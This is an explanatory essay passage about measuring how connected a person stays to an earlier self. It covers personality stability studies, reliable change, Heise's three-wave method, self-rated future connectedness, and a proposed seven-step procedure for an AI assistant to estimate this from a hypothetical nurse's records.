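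A person's rank can also change when their score doesn't. If Ana is the middle nurse and stays at 50 while her colleagues rise to 60 and 80, she drops from second place to third.

Profile stability is how much the relative strength of one person's traits stays the same over time. If Ana was more sociable than organised at 30, her profile stability depends on whether she still is at 50.

Researchers most often use rank order and average level as measures, according to *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019). Neither shows how connected Ana is to her younger self. Parfit's connections hold between the states of one person, whereas a rank-order correlation is a single number for the whole sample, including the people who changed completely.

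Suppose the correlation over twenty years is 0.6, and Ana scored one standard deviation above average at 30. (About two thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) If scores follow a normal distribution, the best guess is that she will score 0.6 standard deviations above average at 50. But the 95% prediction interval runs from about 1.0 standard deviations below average to 2.2 above, a range that includes most of the population. A correlation of 0.6 also doesn't mean that any individual has kept 60% of what was measured.

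### What long studies have found about traits

Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) combined studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people for rank-order stability and 242,542 for change in average level. Rank-order stability rose through early life but showed little sign of rising further after 25, so Ana's years from 30 to 50 fall in the period when it is roughly level. Narrow traits were less stable than broad ones, so an assistant that tracked her tidiness would tend to find more change than one that tracked her overall conscientiousness.

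Researchers disagree about what happens later. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* describes a peak in late adulthood followed by a decline, but Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* that studies have not found this pattern consistently.

Damian and colleagues were the first to compare self-reported personality across fifty years. In 1960, American high-school students with an average age of 16 answered a questionnaire on ten traits, and 1,795 of them answered a shorter version fifty years later. The correlations between their earlier and later scores ranged from 0.09 for impulsiveness to 0.34 for an interest in culture, and averaged 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. The average level of a trait shifted by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly towards greater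 calm, responsibility and consideration for others. Ana has probably changed less than these figures suggest, because her record starts at 30, not in adolescence.

Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, used eight panel studies from four countries, with 166,971 people, to estimate how average levels change between 15 and 90:

| Trait | Change in standard deviations | 99% interval |
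|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.92 to −0.68 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | +0.25 to +0.73 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.61 to −0.21 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | +0.06 to +0.39 |

These changes are about as large as those in life satisfaction and self-esteem. Yet when Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, respondents rated the Big Five among those that change least.

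Wright and colleagues also added up the size of every yearly rise and fall. For conscientiousness the total was 1.91 standard deviations, about four times the net change. Some of that total must be sampling error, because chance rises and falls don't cancel out in such a sum. The problem would be far worse if an assistant did the same with Ana's scores, since one person's scores fluctuate much more than an average over thousands of people.

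### How random error looks like change

In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester* (2025), the least stable trait had a correlation of only 0.54 between two points in a single semester. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation between the first and sixth years was 0.56. The two studies tested different students, but one semester is unlikely to change students as much as a medical degree, so measurement error probably explains much of why the correlation in the semester study was below 1.

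For one person, researchers can use the reliable change index, which divides the difference between two scores by the difference that error alone would typically produce:

index = (X₂ − X₁) / √(2 × SE²), where SE = SD × √(1 − reliability).

X₁ and X₂ are the two scores, SD is the standard deviation of the scores across people, and SE is the typical error in a single score. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change, because error alone would produce one that far from zero only 5% of the time.

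With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, Ana's score has to move by 12.4 points to count as a reliable change. If she goes from 60 to 68, the assistant cannot rule out that she would have scored 68 the first time if it had asked her on a different day. The average decline in extraversion that Wright and colleagues found over twenty years comes to about 2 points on this scale, and a change that size is far too small to detect in one person with one questionnaire at each age.

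Damian and colleagues found that about 40% of people changed reliably on the average trait over fifty years. On at least one of the ten traits, 98% changed reliably, but chance alone would produce at least one such result in about 40% of people if the errors were independent. The finding that 59% changed on four or more traits is much harder to attribute to chance. Many of the people who showed no reliable change on a trait may still have moved by half a standard deviation, which the index would usually not detect.

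The assistant can reduce the error by asking more often. If it averages four sets of answers at each age, the threshold falls from 12.4 points to 6.2, provided the errors are independent. They would not be independent if the person gave all four sets during one miserable month, because the same low mood would affect every set.

### Separating error from change with three measurements

With only two measurements of a group, a low correlation could come from error, change or both. In 1969 the sociologist D. R. Heise published a method that uses three measurements, or waves, to tell error from change.

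Let ρ be the reliability of the questionnaire, which Heise takes to be the same at every wave. Let s₁₂ be the correlation between people's true scores at waves 1 and 2, which is the stability the researcher wants to know. Error shrinks each observed correlation by the factor ρ, so

r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂ and r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃.

Heise also assumes that true scores at wave 3 depend on those at wave 1 only through wave 2. This resembles the condition behind the data processing inequality. It follows that s₁₃ = s₁₂ × s₂₃, and therefore

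r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃.

Multiplying r₁₂ by r₂₃ and dividing by r₁₃ cancels both stabilities and leaves the reliability. Dividing r₁₃ by r₂₃ leaves the stability from wave 1 to wave 2:

ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ and s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃.

If the observed correlations are 0.60 between waves 1 and 2, 0.60 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.45 between waves 1 and 3, the reliability is (0.60 × 0.60)/0.45 = 0.80. The stability is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 from wave 1 to wave 2 and the same from wave 2 to wave 3. From wave 1 to wave 3 it is therefore 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, which the raw correlation of 0.45 underestimates.

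The correction can also change which trait looks more stable. Among the medical students, the correlation between the first and sixth years was 0.62 for openness and 0.58 for conscientiousness. Applying Heise's formulas to the published correlations gives a reliability of 0.94 and a stability of 0.65 for openness, and a reliability of 0.75 and a stability of 0.78 for conscientiousness.

This reversal is fragile. If the long-interval correlation for conscientiousness had been about one standard error lower, at 0.54, the trait's estimated stability would have been 0.67, almost the same as that of openness. Each correlation also comes from a slightly different group of about 200 students. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* says that such estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. With more than three waves, the result may depend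 on which three the researcher picks. The function in R Documentation's *heise* uses the first, middle and last waves by default.

The method can also go wrong in a very large sample if its assumptions fail:

- **Related errors.** People may remember their last answers and repeat them. If this raised both short-interval correlations in the example from 0.60 to 0.65, the estimated reliability would rise to 0.94 and the stability from wave 1 to wave 3 would fall to 0.48. Repeating old answers would make people appear to have changed more.
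- **Unequal reliability.** If reliability differs between waves, the formula gives the reliability of the middle one, and the stabilities are off. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, compares Heise's method with a later one by Wiley and Wiley, which assumes that the amount of error stays constant instead. That is more plausible when the spread of true scores changes, as it might after a training course.
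- **A permanent part.** Suppose half the variation in a trait is permanent and the other half fades gradually, with no measurement error at all. If the fading part correlates at 0.5 from one wave to the next, the observed correlations are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.625. Heise's formula then gives a reliability of 0.90, although the true figure is 1, and overstates the long-interval stability as 0.69.

The last case is realistic for personality. Replication Index (2019) notes that three waves of data are not enough to separate lasting trait differences from changing states, and cites a model that attributes most of the reliable variation to lasting differences.

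Even when all its assumptions hold, Heise's method estimates reliability and stability only for a group. The assistant can use it to estimate how noisy a questionnaire tends to be, but not how much Ana has changed.

### Whether attitudes update or return to a settled level

In Heise's model, real change carries forward, so each person's next move starts from their latest position. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, call this active updating. They compare it with a settled dispositions model, in which people have a fixed level, depart from it temporarily and come back. To tell the two apart, they predict a person's third answer from the first two:

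expected y₃ = α + β × [φ × y₂ + (1 − φ) × y₁].

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. If changes last, the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, and φ is close to 1. If people fluctuate around a fixed level, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which questioned the same adults three times over four years. For most measures, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40% of the measures showed no evidence of updating. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley reanalysed the measures with a different method, treating each of the survey's three panels separately. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%.

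One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again at the third wave. 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample shows evidence of lasting change. The true number may be about twice as high, because the half expected to repeat the new answer by chance would include some people whose opinions had really changed. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer and half of the others did, 37 people had a lasting change, or 1.6% of the sample.

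Both figures are small for two years, but at 1.6% every two years, about 15% of people would change their minds for good over the twenty years between Ana's two ages. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the case for settled attitudes rests on short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from longer ones that attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Measurement error also pushes φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, so their method can miss real updating.

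Changes in public behaviour lasted more often than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and those friends make it easier to keep going. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only respondents aged 30 or under showed any lasting change. If Ana answers for the first time at 41 that nurses should have no say in running their hospital, the assistant should therefore treat the change as temporary until she repeats the answer in later years. Researchers had to infer lasting change from three survey answers per person, but an assistant with twenty years of Ana's answers can check whether she returned to her earlier one.

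### Profiles that match because both are typical

To compare all of Ana's values at once, the assistant could correlate her ratings at 30 with her ratings at 50. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values provides a standard list, which includes benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). In this example with invented ratings, the group average is the same at both ages:

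| Value | Group average | Ana at 30 | Ana at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Universalism | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Security | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Achievement | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Power | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ana's value profiles at 30 and 50 correlate at 0.88 because both resemble the average person's, so the correlation isn't strong evidence that her values have lasted. At 30 she cared more than average about benevolence and universalism and less about security and achievement, but by 50 all of those differences had reversed.

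In 2008, the psychologist Michael Furr proposed a correction that subtracts the group average from each rating before calculating the correlation. The result, called distinctive profile stability, is −1 for Ana.

Damian and colleagues found that, over fifty years, people's trait profiles correlated with their own earlier profiles at 0.37 on average. When they paired each teenager's profile with that of a random person from the follow-up, the average was still 0.25. After Furr's correction, the averages were 0.17 for the real pairs and 0.01 for the random ones, so people kept some of what was distinctive about their profiles, but not much.

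One person's result is very uncertain. With only ten traits, the corrected correlations for random pairs had a standard deviation of 0.35. If Ana scored 0.5, her score would be only 1.4 standard deviations above what the assistant would expect from comparing her with a stranger.

A profile correlation also measures only the shape of a profile. If all of Ana's traits rose by 20 points, the correlation would still be 1. Furr's correction removes any change she shares with everyone else as well, because it subtracts a separate average at each age. If Ana became calmer along with the rest of her generation, her distinctive profile would not show it, but the loss of her anxious temperament would still be a lost connection on Parfit's definition.

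### When the same question changes meaning

All these comparisons assume that a question measures the same thing at both ages, a property called measurement invariance. Researchers test for it by checking, in order, whether the same questions group together at both ages, whether each question tracks the trait equally strongly, and whether people with the same level of the trait give the same answers. They can compare average levels only if the questions pass the last check.

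Answers to individual questions from 1960 survive for only a small part of Damian and colleagues' sample, so they ran these tests on other people, in their twenties and sixties. Every scale passed except the short version of the self-confidence scale, which failed the stage needed for comparing averages.

Passing these tests does not remove every doubt. The average score on one scale, which measured vigour (how physically active people are), was the same at 67 as at 16. People were probably not equally active at both ages, but compared themselves with others of their own age. If the standard of comparison shifts for every item on a scale at once, the tests cannot distinguish that shift from a real difference in the trait.

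Switching questionnaires can also make a trait appear to change. In the same study, sociability seemed to rise by 0.33 standard deviations, but the increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for the shorter form used at the follow-up. An assistant that replaces its questionnaire in Ana's twelfth year should give her both versions at the same time, so it can measure the difference between them.

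Sometimes a survey question keeps the same wording while the thing it refers to changes. Of all the items Kiley and Vaisey studied, confidence in the leadership of the executive branch showed the most updating. Most of the evidence came from the panel in which a new president took office between the first two waves, where φ was 0.95. In a later panel with the same president throughout, φ was 0.57. Similarly, Ana might never change her mind about how much the government should spend on health, but say at 30 that it spends too little and at 50 that it spends the right amount, because spending has risen to the level she always wanted.

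### Values that Ana kept but applies differently

Suppose Ana strongly agrees at both 30 and 50 that nobody should go without treatment because they cannot pay. At 30 she acted on this by organising strikes and saving for a clinic, whereas at 50 she negotiates with insurers. As with More's CIA analyst, her value may have stayed the same while only the means changed.

That conclusion can be too easy to reach, because almost any change looks like a new application of an old value if the value is general enough. Hardly anyone stops "caring about people", but a commitment as specific as "strike whenever the hospital cuts night staff" rarely lasts twenty years. The assistant could therefore get nearly any figure by choosing how generally to describe Ana's values.

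The AI can do better by asking what changed. If Ana now thinks that negotiation gets more patients treated than strikes do, she has kept the value and lost a belief about how to serve it. If she now worries only about patients at her own hospital, the value has narrowed. She might also still believe every word of the statement but put the budget first whenever the two conflict. Her questionnaire answers would then be identical at both ages, but by More's standards the value would have become less central, since one of his signs of a central trait is that it overrides others.

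Ana's response to failure helps separate these cases. If she still had the value and learned that the insurers' discounts were reaching almost nobody, she would have a reason to try something else. If she kept negotiating for the sake of the hospital's income, that would suggest another motive had taken over.

In the case of the clinic's money, the assistant should describe the value at the level of generality that the original instruction depended on. When Ana was young, she wanted strangers who could not pay to get treatment, and she believed a free clinic would provide it. The assistant can record whether that desire and that belief have each lasted, without deciding whether "compassion" in general has.

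### What the assistant could say about Ana

Suppose Ana's extraversion fell from 60 to 46 on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. This 14-point drop exceeds the 12.4 points needed to count as a reliable change, so the assistant can say that she now describes herself as less outgoing than she did at 30. If her conscientiousness rose by 6 points, the assistant should say that the change could be anything from a fall of about 6 to a rise of about 18. It should not tell her that her conscientiousness has not changed, because that is a much stronger claim than her answers support.

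It is harder to turn these changes into scores between 0 and 1, which a weighted average needs. Ana's extraversion fell by 14% of the scale, which suggests a score of 0.86. But she also went from being more outgoing than 84% of people to more outgoing than 34%. If the assistant uses this drop of 50 percentile points instead, the score is 0.50. Parfit's definition gives no basis for choosing between these methods, because under it a trait either persists or doesn't, and extraversion comes in degrees. Telling Ana about the fall itself would be more informative than giving her either score.

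The assistant can describe how her answers about beliefs and values have changed and whether the new answers have lasted. If her answers about patients who cannot pay have stayed within the margin of error for twenty years, it can report finding no sign that she stopped endorsing the value. Her answers alone would not show that she still acts on it.

The published studies help even less in choosing between her two futures. They give a range for the traits of a typical 70-year-old who had Ana's scores at 50. The executive and the nurse start from the same scores, so the range is the same for both. To forecast how the two women would differ, the assistant would need studies of people who faced a similar choice and took different paths. Those studies would also have to account for the differences between people who choose to leave and people who choose to go home.

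## What people's own judgements of connectedness measure

Ana has lived through every change the assistant is trying to measure, so it could ask her how much of the young organiser is left. She could answer in a minute, with a single number. If people answer accurately, the assistant could also calibrate its own estimates against many people's answers. Psychologists have asked thousands of people a version of this question, mostly to find out why so many prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

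### The rating scales

The usual question about connectedness comes from *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (Bartels and Rips, 2010), which adapted it from Shane Frederick's earlier work. Participants think of the characteristics that make them who they are: "personality, temperament, likes and dislikes, beliefs, values, ambitions, goals, ideals". They then rate the connectedness between who they are now and who they expect to be at a later date, from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same").

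Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues instead asked participants to choose from several pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, with one circle for the present self and one for the future self. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, had 94 undergraduates choose from six such pairs, give the 0–100 rating and mark a line. The three answers agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 (1 would be perfect consistency). But all three formats came with much the same instructions, so a fault in the instructions would affect them all.

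The list of characteristics omits memory, the connection Parfit starts from. The question also leaves out causes, so a woman who expects to lose her faith and later regain it for unrelated reasons could still answer 100. The scale measures how similar people expect to be, which is only part of connectedness.

What the numbers mean is also unclear. In *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel (2025) analysed a survey in which 6,394 Americans rated their connectedness to themselves in five years' time. The average was 68 and the most common answer was 100, which taken literally means that no likes or dislikes would change in five years. Answers bunched at both ends and in the middle, so many people may have used the scale to say "different", "the same" or "somewhere in between". A rating of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of anything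 will persist, or that there is twice as much connectedness as at a rating of 40, which is what proportional weighting requires.

Average ratings rose from 55 among people aged 18 to 24 to 83 among those over 75. They also rose with income, from 56 in households with less than $20,000 a year to 75 in those with at least $150,000. Poorer people may really change more, or they may be hoping for a different life. Either way, an assistant that used these ratings as weights would tend to give less importance to the old age of its poorer users.

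### Ratings and patience

Parfit thought people could rationally care less about a future self to whom they are less connected. Bartels and Rips tested whether people do, by comparing ratings of connectedness with temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer people have to wait for it. An earlier study by Frederick had found almost no correlation between such ratings and discounting.

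In their first study, 39 undergraduates rated their connectedness to themselves in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. They also filled in, for example, the amount of money in ten years that they would value as much as $100 tomorrow. The second study extended the comparison to other benefits, such as good days at work. In both studies, the more connected people felt across an interval, the less they discounted benefits over it.

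Time itself could explain that pattern, since later selves are both more distant and less connected. In the remaining three studies, Bartels and Rips therefore described fictional characters who went through a life-changing event, such as a religious conversion, at different points in their futures. Participants decided when each character should receive benefits and bear costs, and they tended to place benefits before the event and costs after it. This shows that people respond to a change in identity they are told about, but not that they can judge how large a change in their own lives was.

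Bartels and Urminsky then tried to alter how connected people felt:

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 141 students about to graduate | A passage said that identity changes radically, or hardly at all, after graduation | To wait a year for a $120 gift card, the "changes" group wanted $67 extra and the "stable" group $51 |
| 118 people aged 18 to 29 | A similar passage, and whether winners could choose the shop later | The "changes" group was less patient whether or not they could choose later |
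| 97 undergraduates | Whether people judged how easily they could give two reasons, or ten, why their identity would stay stable | The ten-reason group would buy a laptop with a falling price 1.8 months sooner |
| 71 adults online | The same | The ten-reason group valued money a year away at 54% of its present worth, the two-reason group at 66% |
| 57 undergraduates | Nothing; they had rated their connectedness three weeks earlier | Ratings correlated with patience at 0.29 |

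The second experiment tested whether the passage made people unsure what they would want in a year. If it did, letting them choose the shop later should have reduced the passage's effect, but it didn't. *Impatience as Intertemporal Egoism* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2010) reports a related experiment in which graduating students who had considered giving ten reasons would pay $14.83 to receive a $95 gift card about a year early, compared with $9.49 for those who had considered giving two.

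In the experiments with two and ten reasons, ten reasons sounded hard to find, and that difficulty made people doubt how stable they were. Among the 97 undergraduates, the average rating on the six-point circle scale was 4.71 in the two-reason group and 4.29 in the ten-reason group, a gap of almost half a standard deviation. Bartels and Urminsky had no reason to think that one group would really change more than the other. If a passing thought can shift Ana's rating that far, an assistant can learn little about her connectedness from a small difference between her answers in two different years.

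Later evidence on the link with patience is mixed. Hershfield and colleagues confirmed in their national sample that people with higher ratings have more savings, but the coefficient fell by three quarters once they allowed for income, age, financial knowledge and similar factors. Savings might also raise the ratings, by making people expect a stable life. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two preregistered replications of a different technique, in which people write a letter to their future self. The results cast doubt on its effects on delinquent decisions and risky investments. These replications did not retest the experiments in the table, but several of those experiments had small samples and p-values not far below the usual 5% threshold, so their true effects may be smaller than reported.

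### Change for the better and for the worse

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked which changes make someone seem like a different person, and found that changes in moral character matter most when people judge others. *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation* describes Strohminger and Nichols's 2015 study of families living with dementia. Relatives felt they had lost more of the person when the disease changed moral behaviour than when it caused other losses, such as memory loss.

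This seems to support More's view that values count for more than memory. But a man whose wife becomes cruel also loses much of what made the marriage good, and his answer may partly express that loss. When people judged themselves in a 2016 study by Stephanie Chen, Urminsky and Bartels, no category of change consistently disrupted their sense of being the same person more than the others. Changes were more disruptive when they affected a causally central feature, meaning one that the person thought was causally linked to many of their other features. Ana's compassion might explain her career, friendships and politics, while another nurse's might explain little beyond her choice of job.

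Several studies also found that people see a change for the worse as a greater break in someone's identity than a change for the better. If a cruel man becomes kind, for example, they tend to say he has revealed his true self.

This is hard to explain if people are counting connections. Suppose one woman goes from kind to cruel, another from cruel to kind, and nothing else about either changes. Each has lost one trait and kept the rest, so by Parfit's definition they have lost the same amount. The second woman would have kept more if she had been kind underneath all along, but showing that would take evidence from her earlier life, such as kindness she had tried to hide, and not just the fact that kindness is good.

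Expectations may explain part of the asymmetry, because people generally expect to improve. Sarah Molouki and Bartels varied whether a change was good or bad separately from whether the person expected it and, in other studies, from whether the person wanted it. Improvements generally disrupted people's sense of continuity less than declines did, but the disruption depended specifically on whether a change matched what they expected and wanted. So Ana might say at 50 that she is the same woman she was at 30 if she had always planned to go into management, but describe a break if the promotion surprised her, even if she had dropped the same beliefs in both cases.

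### Similarity and being the same individual

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that psychologists in this field confuse whether a person is similar to how they were with whether they are the same individual. When a daughter says that her father is "not the same person" since his illness, she doesn't think someone else has replaced him. On this view, the studies of moral change show that people find a man who has become cruel very unlike his former self, but they don't show whether he is still the same individual.

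Urminsky and Bartels reply that people have a third notion in mind, personal continuity, which is the degree to which what defines a person persists. This differs from Parfit's psychological continuity. They point out that someone can say "I lost my grandmother a long time ago" and "I visited my grandmother today" without feeling inconsistent. They also cite research in which the overlap between a person's earlier and later features did not always best predict how continuous others judged the person to be.

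People seem to switch between notions of identity. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues gave people passages like those in Bartels and Urminsky's experiments, then asked them to imagine that they had cheated in an exam. People who had read that identity changes a lot thought they deserved less punishment for cheating a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago. In a second experiment, the passages made no detectable difference to how anxious people felt about a root canal, even one a year away. Apparently they expected to feel the pain themselves however much their characters changed.

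Starmans and Bloom's objection is only a small problem for the assistant's project, because the assistant already assumes that Ana is one human being, and what it wants to measure is closer to similarity than to identity. The reply from Urminsky and Bartels raises a bigger problem. They accept that an expected change can reduce connectedness while leaving a person's sense of continuity intact. Ana could therefore sincerely say that she is still the woman she was at 30, even after losing most of her direct connections to that woman. Although the 0–100 question uses the word "connectedness", people may answer it based on this broader sense of being themselves instead of on their connections.

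### How well people know that they have changed

A rating can be accurate only if people notice how much they change. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) compared people's actual changes in personality, values and performance with the changes they had predicted and the changes they later remembered. On average, people underestimated the size of their changes both when predicting and when remembering. When predicting, they specifically neglected change for the worse, which they did less when remembering.

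This is a serious limitation for Ana's choice between two futures. In the earlier example, the nurse of 70 has lost most of her memories to an illness. But if Ana rated her connectedness to that woman at 50, she would probably imagine returning to her home town in good health.

Studies of particular traits find only moderate agreement between perceived and measured change. *Do people know how they’ve changed?* followed people for 16 weeks and found an average correlation of 0.49, with 39% of responses putting the change in the opposite direction from the measured change. *Do people know how their personality has changed?* followed 290 students through four years of college and found "some correspondence". Correlations were lower in *Subjective experiences of life events match individual differences in personality development*, which looked at people who credited a life event with changing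 them. The change they perceived correlated at 0.22 with their measured short-term change after the event and at 0.28 with their long-term change. It also correlated at 0.16 with the direction most of their traits had been moving before the event, so some people may have credited the event with a change already under way.

These correlations probably understate what people know, because measured change contains the random error of more than one questionnaire. If only half the variation in measured change were real, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28. But the measured changes in personality also came from people's descriptions of themselves. Someone who always describes herself as generous could be wrong in both questionnaires and in her account of how she has changed.

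### Standard, weights or proxy

Ana may be connected to the organiser even if she feels no connection, so her answer shouldn't be treated as final, though it is her life and it may seem presumptuous for software to correct her. Bartels and Urminsky suggest that impatience based on low connectedness could be reasonable, depending on whether the person's beliefs about connectedness are accurate. If those beliefs can be wrong, they cannot also be the standard used to judge their accuracy.

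Using people's own ratings as the standard would also reward an estimator for detecting how they feel about having changed, rather than how connected they are. Suppose two women have each kept 40 of 100 connections over twenty years. One regrets how she has changed and rates herself at 10, while the other is proud of it and rates herself at 75. An estimator that counted connections perfectly would give both women 40, missing the first rating by 30 points and the second by 35. One that ignored connections and detected pride and regret in their messages could match the ratings much better.

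Ratings are more useful as a source of weights, provided the assistant separates importance from approval. It could ask Ana to rate imaginary later selves, changing one kind of connection at a time. Suppose she rates one of them 70. Her rating falls to 58 when the assistant reduces the share of memories kept by 0.4, and to 46 when it instead reduces the share of values kept by 0.4 and replaces the lost values with ones she despises. Values would then seem to count twice as much as memories. But if she admired the replacements, her rating might fall only to 62, and values would seem to count for less than memories. The assistant should therefore use replacements that she considers neither better nor worse, and collect her ratings before the dispute over the clinic gives her a reason to prefer one answer.

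The resulting weights would reflect only how Ana herself, at 50, trades off one psychological feature against another. At 30 she might have put nearly all the weight on her politics, and the assistant would still need a reason to prefer one set of weights to the other.

Her overall rating is best treated as one more proxy. It can reflect things missing from the archive, such as a conviction she has never written down. If she gives a rating of 20 although her answers about patients have barely changed, the assistant should ask what she thinks she has lost. She may name something its questionnaires missed, which is evidence about a connection. Or she may say she is ashamed of having crossed a picket line, which could be a sign that she still holds the value she feels she betrayed.

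### Comparing ratings with measured overlap

Molouki and colleagues' study compared people's beliefs about change with measured change. To find out what the overall rating measures, researchers would need to compare it with all the main kinds of connection in the same people. They could start by measuring several hundred adults' traits, values and beliefs twice within a month to estimate random error. They would also record each person's long-term plans and a sample of events from their life, and ask them to predict how connected they will be to their present self in ten years.

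Ten years later, participants would rate their connectedness to their earlier selves before taking any other test, so that failing to recall an event in the memory test could not lower their rating. They would then repeat the original measures and try to recall the events. For each change, they would say whether they had expected it, had wanted it and now thought it was for the better. The researchers could then see how well the retained shares predict the ratings among people who feel much the same about their changes, and how much approval and expectation improve the prediction.

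The study would need about 200 people at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and measured overlap. It would have to start with many more, since only 57 of Bartels and Urminsky's 94 undergraduates returned after just three weeks. It would be cheaper to add the rating question to the next wave of a panel study that has people's trait scores from decades ago, but that version would have no record of events to check their memories against.

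If measured overlap predicted the ratings well and approval added little to the prediction, an assistant with few records of a person's past could reasonably rely on asking the person. If the ratings depended mostly on approval, Ana's rating would still show how she feels about her younger self. She might want that feeling to count in the decision about the clinic, but the assistant should then record it as a feeling, not as an estimate of how much of the organiser remains.

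## How an AI could estimate connectedness from a person's records

Nobody appears to have published a system that estimates how connected a person is to an earlier self. The closest work concerns AI agents. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* adds a consistency test to its continuity score. A researcher asks an agent the same question about identity many times and compares the answers. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), a design for artificial characters with lasting personalities, leaves the criteria for such a character's continuity to future work. But researchers have tested language models on most of the separate tasks that an estimator for people would have to perform, such as inferring someone's values from messages or predicting their survey answers. We can judge fairly well from those tests which steps would work for Ana now.

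### A procedure in seven steps

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the two dates | The whole archive | Two matched sets of records, each covering about a year | One of the years was unusual |
| 2. Extract connections | Both sets and one fixed list of questions | Passages about memories, plans, values and traits | Different kinds of text reveal different things |
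| 3. Hide the dates and score | Shuffled passages without dates, ages or job titles | Scores for each date | The subject matter gives the date away |
| 4. Correct for error | Ana's scores, plus comparison scores | Rescaled scores | The comparisons don't match Ana's case |
| 5. Check causes | Apparent links and the records from the years between | Links marked as confirmed, rejected or unknown | Records seldom state motives |
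| 6. Combine | Four scores and a range of weights | A range of totals | The range is too wide to use |
| 7. Report an interval | The totals and a list of what is missing | The lowest and highest defensible figures | Records don't go missing at random |

Each "date" should cover about a year, because a single month might fall during a strike or after a death in Ana's family. The text from the two years should also match in kind and amount. If the assistant has 50,000 words from Ana at 30 and 500,000 from Ana at 50, a conviction she held at 30 is more likely to turn up in the later text simply because there is more of it, which raises the retained share. The larger set also contains more values, which lowers the inherited share. Drawing 50,000 words from each year avoids both effects.

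*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes software that turns a record of what someone does on a computer into short statements about them, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the software gives "User is invited to friend's wedding" a score of 1.0, and gives a guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit 0.4. The assistant could use this format for the extraction, storing "wants strangers to get free treatment" with a confidence score and the passages that support it.

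The memory score has to come from a probe test instead, because nothing Ana wrote at 30 shows what she would remember at 50.

The same model should score both sets. Records have an advantage over questionnaires here because the assistant can rescore Ana's messages from twenty years ago when a better model comes out, but it can't go back and give her a better questionnaire at 30.

If the records identify Ana as a young union organiser and later as a middle-aged manager, a model can fill gaps with what such people are usually like. Removing dates and job titles helps, as does mixing Ana's passages with other people's and scoring each one in a separate session. Some clues to the date will remain, such as a reference to an election. To check how much they reveal, the assistant can have a second model guess which of the two years each passage comes from. If the guesses are right much more than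 half the time, the dates can still be inferred from the text.

For the correction in step 4, the assistant needs two comparisons. One is between two halves of the same year of Ana's life, when she has hardly changed. The other is between Ana and strangers. The corrected score is

(Ana at 30 and 50 − strangers) / (same year − strangers).

Suppose Ana's trait profiles at 30 and 50 have a similarity of 0.70. Profiles from two halves of the same year's records have a similarity of 0.85, and profiles of strangers have a similarity of 0.60, so her corrected score is (0.70 − 0.60)/(0.85 − 0.60) = 0.40. Now suppose her records at 30 are mostly messages to friends and those at 50 are mostly work emails. She also wrote some messages to friends at 50, and when the assistant compares these with her work emails from that year, the similarity is only 0.75. Using 0.75 instead of 0.85 as the upper comparison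 raises her score to 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so much of the apparent change came from comparing different kinds of writing.

In step 5, the AI searches the records from the years between for signs of whether Ana kept a conviction throughout or dropped it and formed it again later.

By step 6, it might have these ranges, some of them based on examples from earlier sections:

| Kind of connection | Range | Why it is a range |
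|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.14 to 0.37 | The assistant tested only 50 events |
| Intentions | 0.35 to 0.50 | Three of her 20 plans may match later acts by coincidence |
| Values | 0.55 to 0.80 | At 50 she still voices 11 of 20 convictions, rejects 4 and never mentions 5 |
| Traits | 0.40 to 0.67 | The kind of writing changed |

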